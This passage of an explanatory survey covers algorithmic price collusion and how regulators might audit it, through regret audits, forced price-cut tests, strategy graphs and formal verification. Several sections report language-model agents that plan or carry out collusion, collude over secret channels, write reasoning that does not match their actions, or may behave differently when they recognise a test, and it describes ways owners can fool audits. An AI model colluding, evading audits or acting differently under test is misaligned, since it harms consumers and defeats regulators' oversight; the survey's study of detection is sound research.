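| Mean-based, no regret | Mean-based, no regret | Close to cost |
| No external regret | No external regret | Can stay high |
| No swap regret | No external regret | Can stay high |
| No swap regret | Best random prices | About 74% of monopoly price |

Maiti and colleagues prove that in a market with three or more sellers, the price falls to cost if two of them have no swap regret. This result depends on the cheapest seller getting every customer. If products differ, a third seller could probably keep its price high and still keep the customers who prefer its product.

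Even a single no-regret seller can lower prices in a large market. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts with N agents in an equilibrium that may hold the price as high as 1. One seller, whose profit is no higher than the median, then takes over its own pricing and follows a no-regret strategy. The average price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, which is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. If M sellers switch, whoever they are, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), or 0.09 for five. The result for a single switch assumes that the other agents don't know who has switched. If they know this and can adapt, the price can stay high however many sellers there are.

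### Would sellers adopt such rules?

A no-regret program has some advantages for its owner. Hartline shows that a rival facing a program with no swap regret can't gain more by manipulating it than by openly committing to a strategy in advance. Mean-based programs lack this protection, because a rival can build up a misleading record and then exploit it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that Q-learners learn far faster if they update their estimates for all prices at once, and that they then usually settle on competitive prices. A firm that wants its program to learn quickly might therefore choose this kind out of self-interest.

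But a seller can lose profit by adopting such a rule. In the example with one customer per period, two sellers without swap regret earn almost nothing, while each earns about 0.37 if only one of them complies. The first seller loses nothing by adopting the rule, but the second would give up nearly all its profit by joining. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) observes that a firm may prefer Q-learning because it makes coordination easier and raises profits.

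Researchers disagree about how strong this temptation is when firms choose their software strategically. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) models a game in which each firm chooses a trained program and how it adapts once deployed. When costs were equal, Q-learning, UCB and language models each had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that the usual practice of letting a Q-learner's exploration fade is not a best reply to a rival who does the same. When firms instead choose fixed settings for their Q-learners, the only symmetric equilibrium has prices slightly above the competitive level. The results are compatible because the first paper allows many more kinds of program, but together they give a regulator little reason to rely on voluntary adoption.

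A mandate would be easiest on a marketplace that supplies the pricing software. For other markets, Hartline suggests estimating each seller's regret from market data, so that firms can keep their code private. In either case, the owner can misuse an approved program by giving it false information. If two sellers with a unit cost of 1 both report their cost as 1.531, their domination-avoiding agents will converge to 1.925, the monopoly price. Each owner has some reason to exaggerate its cost, because the rival's program responds to a higher price by raising its own. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* cites a similar finding by Kolumbus and Nisan for auctions, where owners who misstate an item's value to their no-regret bidding programs can produce collusive outcomes.

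### Language models

Nobody builds a general language model to meet a regret bound. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested models on repeated decisions and repeated games, and found that average regret shrank over time in a large share of cases. This result covers particular models and tasks, whereas the convergence theorem requires a guarantee against every possible rival. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) uses swap regret directly as a training loss, but studies this in a single-layer model.

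Better models will not necessarily come closer to the guarantee. A capable model could run multiplicative weights exactly if its owner asked it to. But it can also foresee price wars, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit gives it a reason to avoid them. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment wrote plans to do so.

A firm could instead use the language model only to classify market conditions, not to set the price. The model would read the news, the weather and the stock list, and sort each period into one of a few categories, such as "holiday weekend". A separate domination-avoiding learner for each category would then set the price. Nisan and Zerah's proof for agents with memory covers this arrangement, because it holds even if an adversary chooses the category. In a market with stable costs and demand, prices would therefore converge to the competitive level even if two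 firms' language models picked categories to collude. Each extra category slows the learning, since its learner has to start from nothing. The guarantee fails if the model can override the price, reset a learner or change the costs that learner uses, so an inspector would have to check the model's permissions.

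## Can an auditor find collusion in the records?

An auditor who isn't allowed to read a firm's pricing program can still examine what the program did. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that every seller would have to pass, using data that the seller's own program collects while it sets prices. They prefer this to reading code because a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. They also distrust laboratory tests, since a program might behave well during tests and not otherwise, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Because firms want to keep their methods confidential, regulators also have to choose how much an authority may see, from complete code to part of a price history (*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, 2026).

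### What the seller records

An auditor who sees only prices and sales cannot tell collusion at a price of 1.925 from honest competition between sellers with higher costs. The audit therefore requires sellers to choose their prices partly at random. In each period, each seller records the probability it gave to every price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. The auditor uses the random draws to learn how customers respond to prices the seller would not otherwise charge.

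The auditor uses these records to calculate calibrated regret, which is another name for swap regret. Let wₜ(p) be the probability of charging p in period t, and xₜ(p) the share of customers who would have bought at that price, with the rivals' prices in that period held fixed. For a seller with unit cost c, the calibrated regret over T periods is

R(c) = sum over all prices p of the largest value, over replacements p′, of (1/T) Σₜ wₜ(p) [(p′ − c) xₜ(p′) − (p − c) xₜ(p)]

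The seller's records contain xₜ only for the price it drew. For every other price, the auditor needs an estimate:

x̂ₜ(p) = xₜ(p) / wₜ(p) if the seller drew p in period t, and 0 if it did not

Suppose a seller charges 1.625 in 3 percent of periods and sells to 65.6 percent of customers when it does. The estimate is 0.656 / 0.03, or about 21.9, in those periods and zero in all the others. Its average is 0.656, which is correct, but it varies a great deal from period to period, and the swings are larger for prices that the seller rarely charges.

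Sellers may also know things that the auditor does not. A hotel in a business district charges more on weekdays, and so do its competitors, because they all know when business travellers come. Calibrated regret accounts for such knowledge even if the auditor lacks it, because a hotel that uses it charges different prices at different times, and the formula checks each price separately.

Private knowledge gives sellers another way to collude without external regret. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66, well above its competitive price of about 0.55. The other can recognise customers with little to spend, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, but it has calibrated regret because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

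### The colluding sellers under audit

The regulator sets a target r for regret and a range in which the seller's cost must lie. The auditor finds the cost in that range that gives the lowest estimated regret, then adds a margin for statistical error to that estimate. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below r will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is above 2r at every cost in the range will almost certainly fail.

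The table covers the two sellers who hold the price at 1.925 by threat. Their true unit cost is 1, and r is set at 0.01. The table leaves out the periods in which they charge random prices.

| Assumed unit cost | Profit at 1.925 | Best profit against a rival at 1.925 | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.074 |
| 1.10 | 0.301 | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| 1.20 | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.030 |
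| 1.30 | 0.228 | 0.243 | 0.015 |
| 1.40 | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.005 |
| 1.531 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.000 |

If the regulator knows that the cost is 1, each seller's regret is 0.074 and both fail. They also fail if the regulator knows only that the cost is between 0.9 and 1.1, because even the most favourable cost in that range leaves a regret of 0.050. Both pass once the range extends to about 1.27, which is 27 percent above the true cost. The range doesn't need to reach 1.531, the cost at which a price of 1.925 would be fully competitive.

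A seller can charge more than the competitive price and still pass the audit, even if nobody lies about costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* simulates two Q-learners without memory, with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its true cost but pass if a cost of 0.3 seemed plausible. The paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter.

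### How much data?

Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit is reliable with confidence 1 − α after

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p_max / r)² × (1/w_min + 1)²

periods, where k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, and w_min is the lowest probability that the seller ever gives to any price. Suppose a seller in the logit market chooses among five prices from 1.325 to 1.925 and gives each at least 3 percent. With r = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 15 billion periods, or 1.7 million years of hourly prices. One period may be a single customer, so a website that draws a new price for each of ten million customers a day would need about four years.

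The formula gives an amount of data that is certain to be enough, but much less may be sufficient. A rough calculation for a single replacement, 1.625 in place of 1.925, suggests that 220,000 periods would bring the likely error down to 0.01, which is still 25 years of hourly prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the required amount is large and recommends the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. Its own simulation lasted a million rounds. For that many rounds, the audit's formula gives a margin for error of about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. The comparison with a threshold of 0.006 must therefore leave the margin out, because no seller could have passed with it included.

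More random pricing would reduce the data needed, but it would also reduce profit. Giving each of the five prices at least a 3 percent chance means choosing at random 15 percent of the time. Against a rival who charges 1.475, this would cost a competitive seller about 3 percent of its profit. It would also add about 0.006 to the seller's regret, more than half of what the target allows. Almost any program that already prices well could take part, because Hartline and colleagues show how to add random prices to an existing program without redesigning it.

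The audit also depends on sellers truthfully recording how they chose their prices. A colluding seller could charge 1.625 when it knew few customers were around and report the choice as a random draw. Low prices would then look unprofitable, and the seller's regret would look small. Hartline and colleagues assume that sellers do draw at random, and expect cryptography to let them prove it. Without that proof, a regulator who accepted the seller's own account of its probabilities could be misled.

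### Prices that the seller never charges

The original audit requires the seller to give every price some probability in every period. Many honest sellers would fail because they rule out some prices. A shop may never charge 3.00 because it prefers 2.99, or it may avoid a price that it knows would be a mistake that day.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement. For a price that the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the records allow. Raising a price cannot increase sales, so a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would sell no more at 3.00 than it does at 2.99. If the seller has never charged a lower price either, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The resulting figure, called pessimistic calibrated regret, is the highest regret consistent with the records.

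This barely affects the shop, but it puts a seller that never experiments at a disadvantage. The honest seller with a cost of 1.531 charges 1.925 and earns 0.144. If it has tried no other price, the auditor must allow that every customer might have bought at 1.90, for a profit of 0.369. The seller's pessimistic regret at its true cost is then at least 0.225, three times a colluder's actual regret. To clear itself, the seller has to try prices down to about 1.68, because below that it would earn less than it does now even if every customer bought.

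The paper proves that no reliable audit could be more lenient than the refined audit. An audit is reliable here if, given enough data, it does not underestimate a seller's regret. Two markets may produce the same records but differ in what customers would have done at the untried prices. Since the auditor can't tell them apart, a reliable audit must report the higher regret. The refined audit reports no more than that in the long run. It will still fail some competitive sellers, but only those whose records are consistent with high regret.

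The refinement can also work without recorded probabilities if the program changes its behaviour slowly. The auditor can then use the share of periods within a time window in which the program charged each price. Nobody has yet designed a test of whether a program changes slowly enough.

### What does a failed audit prove?

A seller with high regret has failed to charge the most profitable prices for the market it faced, and collusion is one possible reason. A seller that hasn't updated its price for a year will also fail the audit, and a discounter may too. Suppose a new shop with a cost of 1 charges 1.20 to attract regular customers while its rival charges 1.473. It earns 0.145 per period and could have earned 0.223, so its regret is 0.078, slightly more than that of sellers who collude at 1.925. Even if the audit allows for costs from 0.9 to 1.1, the shop's lowest regret is 0.055 and it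 still fails. A regulator could spare such shops by acting only when a lower price would have been more profitable, but the proposed audit doesn't make this distinction.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts that algorithms that optimise poorly will fail the audit. It argues that firms buy pricing software to make money, and that good software is easy to find. This is a reasonable defence of the audit as a technical standard, like an emissions limit for cars, but a failed audit would be a poor basis for accusing a firm of collusion. Hartline writes in a later review that the method identifies both sellers with bad algorithms and sellers whose algorithms have learned to collude. An auditor would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

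A pass also applies only to the audited run of a program. A program that decides at random whether to collude passes if it happens to compete in that run. Two sellers with trigger strategies would pass during a price war, when each charges 1.473 and neither could do better, though the same strategies fail the audit when the price is 1.925.

If every seller in a market passes the audit when its true cost is used, prices must be close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game, so threats cannot be keeping them high. One seller's pass is little evidence about the rest. A no-regret program facing the random pricer from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* would pass, although customers in that market pay about 74 percent of the monopoly price. Xu and colleagues add that bidders who coordinate through a shared random signal can have no more regret than equally erratic honest bidders,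 so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders also passes the coordinating ones.

### When rivals buy the same software

Some tests examine how firms behave as a group. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, considers a software company that sells one pricing program to many competing firms. A firm may buy the program for an innocent reason, since it can help the firm respond to changes in demand, so Harrington tests whether the firms decided together to adopt it.

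The test depends on what the software company can charge. A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the program and its profit without it. Suppose each firm decides independently whether to buy. If the program keeps prices high, a firm without it can undercut the firms that use it and gain more from their high prices than they do. High prices would therefore reduce the amount each firm is willing to pay for the program. The software company does better by leaving the average price at the competitive level and making the price respond strongly to demand.

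If the firms have agreed that either all of them adopt the program or none do, a firm can't refuse it and undercut the adopters, because its refusal means nobody has the program. The software company then earns the most by maximising the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The more firms belong to the cartel, the fewer outsiders can undercut it and the higher it sets the price.

In Harrington's model, a firm that charges p while its rivals charge P on average sells a − bp + dP units, where a varies with demand and averages μ. When firms adopt independently, the average price is

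(μ + bc) / (2b − d)

however many of them adopt. With the values that Harrington uses for illustration (b = 1, d = 0.75, c = 10 and μ = 100), the formulas give these average prices:

| Share of firms that adopt | Independent adoption: all firms | Coordinated adoption: adopters | Coordinated adoption: others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |
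| 100% | 88 | 205 | none left |

An investigator could look for any of three signs in the table: adopters' prices rise with adoption, other firms' prices rise with adoption, or adopters charge more than other firms. Harrington recommends relying on the first, because other firms may take time to notice that they can charge more. Adopters may also have lower costs, which would hide the difference in prices between the two groups.

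To run the test, an investigator needs data from several markets or years on which firms adopted the program, what they charged, and what else affected their prices. The test doesn't require a cost estimate or random pricing. But the result can mislead if firms with high costs adopt first, because the average price may fall as others adopt the program, even in a cartel. It can also mislead if the data come mainly from booms. Prices respond more strongly to demand as adoption spreads, so in a boom they would rise with adoption even without an agreement.

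An investigator with access to the program can avoid the second problem by testing it at many levels of demand and seeing how its prices change with the adoption rate. Greater adoption raises prices at nearly all levels of demand if there is an agreement, but only when demand is above average if there isn't.

Harrington, who has since been retained by a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel pricing software, offers the test as one piece of evidence among others. The study of German petrol stations is a proof of concept, since margins rose only where all the competing stations had adopted the software. However, Harrington's model lets the program respond to demand but not to rivals' prices, so it leaves out learned punishment and quick price matching, which could raise margins in the German case even if the stations adopted the software independently. A positive result is therefore good evidence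 that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that anybody agreed to adopt it.

### Bids that stand too far apart

Auctions for public contracts give investigators better evidence than shop prices do, because the rules determine exactly who would have won if a bid had been different. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bids in data from Japan.

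Suppose a builder wins contracts with bids of around 100, and the next-lowest bid is almost never below 103. The builder could raise all its bids by 2 percent and lose hardly any work, so a competitive firm would do so. A cartel may leave the gap to make sure that its chosen firm wins. Chassang and colleagues show that the extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the bidders know about one another, and they build tests that also allow for differences between contracts that the investigator cannot see.

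Like the regret audit, the screen looks for profit that the firm could have earned but didn't. It needs every firm's bids and works only where the auction rules are known, but it doesn't need random bids and allows a firm's costs to differ from one contract to the next. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* notes that the screen also considers a narrower set of alternatives, in which the firm raises or lowers all its bids by the same proportion.

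An investigator can also look at how bids respond to a change in the auction rules. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) studies Japanese procurement auctions that introduced a minimum price. If bidders are competing, a minimum price should not lower winning bids. But it limits how harshly a cartel can punish a member with a price war, so some members may start to undercut the others. Winning bids fell after the change, which is evidence that a cartel had been operating.

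A third test compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. When two competing bids are almost equal, chance should decide which is slightly better, so the two groups should look alike on average. If narrow winners consistently have less unfinished work than narrow losers, for example, the firms may be taking turns. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, applied a test of this kind to contracts from Japan's infrastructure ministry, which runs about 9,000 auctions a year and scores each bid by its quality divided by its price. They identified 242 firms whose bids didn't look competitive.

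They then wrote to a random selection of these firms, explaining the test and telling them they had failed it. Afterwards, the test no longer detected collusion among the firms that received letters, though it still did among the others. But the level of their bids and the quality of their proposals did not change significantly. More of their bids were above the ministry's secret maximum price and so had no chance of winning, and firms that won narrowly still tended to have less unfinished work. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms had probably kept colluding and learned to hide it, and they advise regulators to be careful about what they reveal.

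A regulator can't keep the regret audit secret, since sellers have to collect the data for it, but Harrington argues that a published test can still work if evading it is expensive. The Japanese builders seem to have found a cheap way to pass. To pass the regret audit while charging 1.925, a seller would have to give up the profit from collusion, falsify its records, or persuade the regulator that its cost might be 1.27, and the last is probably the cheapest.

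## Can an auditor test the strategies directly?

Sellers' records cover only the pricing decisions they made. An auditor with working copies of the pricing programs can also test how they would respond to a price cut that no seller has tried. Colluding sellers keep prices high through the threat of retaliation against such a cut. Calvano and colleagues ran this test in the laboratory by forcing one program to cut its price, and later researchers have turned the experiment into an audit.

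### One forced price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, run the test on language models and Q-learners as follows:

1. Let the agents play until their prices settle.
2. Copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers it will draw.
3. In one copy, lower one agent's price by 10 percent for a single period. Change nothing in the other copy.
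4. Let both copies continue, and compare the rival's prices in the two.
5. Compare the first agent's discounted profit over the next few periods in the two copies, to see whether the cut paid.

If both sellers charge 1.81 and the auditor forces one down to 1.63 in one copy, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of that copy and 1.81 in the other copy. Its response is therefore 1 per unit of the cut.

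Ordinary competitors also respond to price cuts, so a response above zero does not by itself show punishment. When a rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, a seller's most profitable price for a single period falls from 1.66 to about 1.55, a response of about 0.41 per unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu put this competitive baseline between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. A grim trigger strategy that answers the same cut by dropping from 1.925 to 1.473 has a response of 1.7.

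Tran and Yu count a rival's response to a forced price cut as punishment if the response exceeds the baseline and the cut is unprofitable. The second condition matters because retaliation can be too weak to deter a cut. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that the rival retaliated in about 20 percent of the runs where a forced cut was profitable.

The test worked on agents known to punish. The measured response was 1.3 for Q-learners and 1.72 for language models instructed to punish. Tran and Yu also ran pairs of copies without any cut to see how often they differed by chance. Copies of models on the researchers' own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of cases, but copies of models reached through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23 to 45 percent. An auditor of a commercial model would therefore need many more repetitions.

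### Equal prices, different strategies

Tran and Yu used the test to compare two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They trained one version against a rival that always copied the model's last price and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version then played against a copy of itself. The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Rival in training | Price against its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
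|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Keeps undercutting | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, and inspecting their prices could not have told them apart. The first version had learned to avoid punishment but did not punish undercutting itself, so either owner could have gained by undercutting. The second had learned to match price cuts, which deterred a 10 percent cut by its copy. Training against the undercutting rival did not reliably produce this deterrence, which appeared in only four of nine runs.

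Of nine language models that received only written instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished. Its response was 1.01, compared with a baseline of 0.37, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. An agent may therefore be ready to punish even in a market where prices are low.

The study also weakens an older kind of evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by measuring how much an agent's price followed its rival's previous price, and found a coefficient of about 0.10 in the more collusive case. But when Tran and Yu told a model to care only about the current period, which removes any reason to punish, the coefficient was 0.21.

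Rivals may not notice a single price cut if they cannot see one another's offers. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates four generators that see electricity prices across a network but not one another's bids. One generator deviates throughout the test, each period making the bid that would earn it the most if the others repeated their last bids. The researchers check whether the others lower their bids, reduce the deviator's profit and then gradually raise their bids again.

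They add two checks. The first retrains the agents with little memory and little weight on future profits, which should lower prices if collusion had raised them. The second has all the generators switch in turn to seeking short-term profit, and tests whether those that switch first gain briefly and then end up worse off. High profits came with these signs of collusion in some of the simulated markets but not in others.

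### Does the punishment deter every deviation?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that forcing a seller to cut its price can still give misleading results. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, switched off all learning and forced a cut. The familiar price war and recovery followed, and the cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But when they instead forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival usually also responded by lowering its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible histories led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time.

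The fact that prices recover is therefore poor evidence of a threat. The response to a price rise is harder to interpret, because a punishment strategy may react to any departure from the expected price path, including increases.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also looked for the most profitable series of moves against each program, not just the best single price cut. A computer can find this series exactly because there are only 225 histories. It raised the deviator's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and each program was already a best reply to the other in only one pair. The gain was still 10.4 percent in five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as pairs did in the original experiment. The programs deterred the simple price cut that researchers usually test, but not a more profitable series of moves.

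This shows that an auditor who tests only one price cut has not established an equilibrium. The punishment may still have been useful, since neither program in a pair was looking for the cleverer plan. The auditor can compute the best deviation against a small program. With a language model, the nearest substitute would be to train another agent to exploit it, but if that agent found no profitable plan, it might just have been badly trained.

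If the programs are small enough, the auditor can also check what each would charge after every possible price history. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* maps the results, with an arrow from each history to the one that follows it. With three prices and one period of memory, there are nine histories. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine arrows lead straight to the low price. In a collusive one, seven lead first to the low price, and the sellers return to the high price only from there. The auditor looks for this bottleneck and needs no information about costs or demand.

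Among 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, bottleneck size had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit index. The method misses grim triggers, because sellers who punish forever never return to the high price. It classes 28 of the three-price game's 101 equilibria as competitive, but 27 of those 28 contain a grim trigger. Q-learners seldom learn such strategies, but a programmer could write one in a few lines.

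### A table of whole strategies

A forced cut tests programs that firms have already chosen. An auditor may also want to know which choices would last. One way to find out is to treat each whole strategy as a single option and let every strategy play against every other. The auditor records the average profits in a table and looks for combinations in which neither owner would gain by switching strategies.

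The table below does this for three simple strategies in the usual market. It gives a seller's average profit over a long run, so the first period has little effect on the average.

| Own strategy | Rival always charges 1.473 | Rival always charges 1.925 | Rival uses a grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| Always 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Grim trigger at 1.925 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

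Two combinations are stable: both sellers always charge 1.473, or both use a grim trigger. The auditor cannot tell from the table which of these the sellers will reach. If the auditor had not thought to include the grim trigger, only the competitive price of 1.473 would be stable, and the market would look safe.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* applies the method to trained programs. The researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and scored each program by its profit with its training partner and against an opponent that knows its strategy and plays the best reply. They used the scores to sort the programs into groups, such as colluders that are easy to exploit and colluders that are not. In their game, each firm chooses a group and how fast its program keeps learning after deployment. The researchers drew programs from each group, paired those that had not trained together, and let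 them play for 10,000 periods, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose fast-learning programs that colluded but could be exploited, and they captured about 70 percent of the possible extra profit. In another equilibrium, the sellers chose at random among several options and captured about 50 percent. When one seller's cost was 0.8, that seller did best with a program that colluded little, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits even with more unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings.

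The researchers also tested GPT-5 mini, with only four prices and 50 periods to limit the expense. They varied its instructions and the history it was given before play. In three of the six versions, that history was a record of play against a program that colludes and is hard to exploit. For two of these three, it was stable for both firms to choose the same version, and profits were then close to the monopoly level. With no history and no advice on strategy, the model charged the competitive price unless play began at high prices. An auditor who tested the model this way would therefore have missed the collusion.

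### Proving what holds in equilibrium

Computer scientists have tried to replace such trials with proofs. An ordinary proof of safety covers everything that other agents could do, which can be too strict. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would do best to stay locked in a garage if all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger. Rational verification instead considers only cases where the other agents pursue their own goals.

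Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, study its central problem, known as E-Nash:

Given a game and a property φ, is there a Nash equilibrium whose path of play satisfies φ?

They write φ in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, φ could be "the price eventually rises above 1.70 and stays there". A designer who wants to forbid this hopes that no equilibrium satisfies φ. To check that a good property holds in every equilibrium, the designer asks whether any equilibrium satisfies its negation. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes a program called EVE that answers both kinds of question and can also produce the equilibrium strategies.

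The folk theorem already shows that high-price equilibria exist in an ordinary repeated market with patient sellers. The method would be more useful for testing a new market rule, because a proof that no such equilibrium remains would cover strategies that nobody had thought to try.

The difficulty depends on how the agents' goals and the property are written. The simpler form in the table, GR(1), covers statements such as "if customers keep arriving, the price keeps returning to 1.473".

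| Agents' goals | Property | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |

The time needed to solve a problem in the first row can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n reflects the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5, and a number with 309 digits for n = 10. Sellers who maximise average profit fall in the third and fourth rows, which are much easier, though no known method is fast in every such case. Real sellers rarely know everything about one another, and when agents have only partial information about the game, the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

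To check a particular program, the auditor has to add a complete description of it to the game. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies a version of this problem, in which one agent's strategy is fixed and must achieve its goal whatever rational replies the others make. A Q-learner's table of 225 rows is small enough to describe this way, but a language model that reads 100 periods of prices has far too many possible histories. Auditors therefore cannot routinely verify large learned agents unless somebody finds a much smaller model that describes them accurately. Learned agents also may not be in equilibrium, in which case a proof about equilibria does not cover them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that all but one of their pairs were not in equilibrium.

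### Plans and actions in a team

Auditors of language models can read what agents write to one another and to themselves. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text reveals collusion in teams that share a goal, such as moving patients between hospitals, assigning software tasks or scheduling meetings. Collusion here means some members coordinate against the team's goal, so it need not involve a threat.

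The researchers measure each agent's regret, again holding the others' actions fixed, and calculate

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it

If the suspected members have an average regret of 0.05 and the others 0.20, the advantage is 0.15. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models, with and without telling the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

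| | No instruction to collude | Instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting. The rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence for this, because about half would show some rise by chance even if the channel had no effect. The channel also let the two agents communicate more, which might have helped them even if they had no intent to harm the team.

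The evidence for a gap between words and actions is stronger. Changes in advantage correlated only weakly with changes in message ratings (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), so a model's messages were a poor guide to what it did. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They may have lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of departments often failed.

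An agent's private reasoning is not a sufficient sign either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine language models with their pricing and found no reliable link between how accurately a model described its behaviour and how much it colluded. Models may also write about retaliation without carrying it out. In Tran and Yu's experiments, several open models mentioned price wars in up to 16 percent of their responses but never waged one. An auditor can use such passages to choose which price cuts to test, but should base the verdict on how the agents react to those cuts.

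### Why one certificate does not cover a market

If a regulator certifies every program that does not punish price cuts, some certified programs can still help keep prices high when another seller's response would deter cuts. The model that Tran and Yu trained against the price-copying rival would pass this test. During training, it learned to charge almost exactly the monopoly price because that rival would have matched any cut.

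An auditor may learn just as little about other markets from a failed test. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learners from different training runs without further learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Most of the programs also undercut an unfamiliar opponent playing a grim trigger strategy that started at a high price, with 77 percent doing so within four periods and setting off a permanent price war. But newly paired programs can still reach high profits if they keep learning, as those in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* did within 10,000 periods.

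The histories used in the test matter as much as the rivals. In the pair that Tran and Yu trained against an undercutting rival, price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable and cuts of 20 percent were not, so the result depends on the size of the cut. A program that punishes only the third cut in a row would pass any test that lasts one period. In another experiment, the researchers forced price wars into a model's training. The model learned to wage them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those in which it had practised.

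A certificate also applies only to the version that the auditor tested. The program's owner may later retrain it or change the prompt. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 trained models, 12 switched from the price they had learned to the reference price. A regulator would need proof that the certified program, with the same prompt and settings, is the one that sets prices in the market.

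Some agents may behave differently if they recognise a test, as Lee and Park warn. A forced price cut is harder to recognise than an interview, because the rival sees only a lower price, which it might meet on any day. But an agent that reads live news and stock levels could still recognise the test without convincing copies of both, and the auditor may not be able to build them. In that case, Tran and Yu suggest comparing responses across similar real markets, though the results are less precise.

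The regulator could certify combinations of programs instead of single ones, but the number of tests grows quickly. If ten pricing programs are on sale, a market with two sellers has 55 possible combinations and a market with three has 220. Whenever one supplier updates its program, 55 of the three-seller combinations need a new test.

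## Do instructions, penalties or changed surroundings work on agents?

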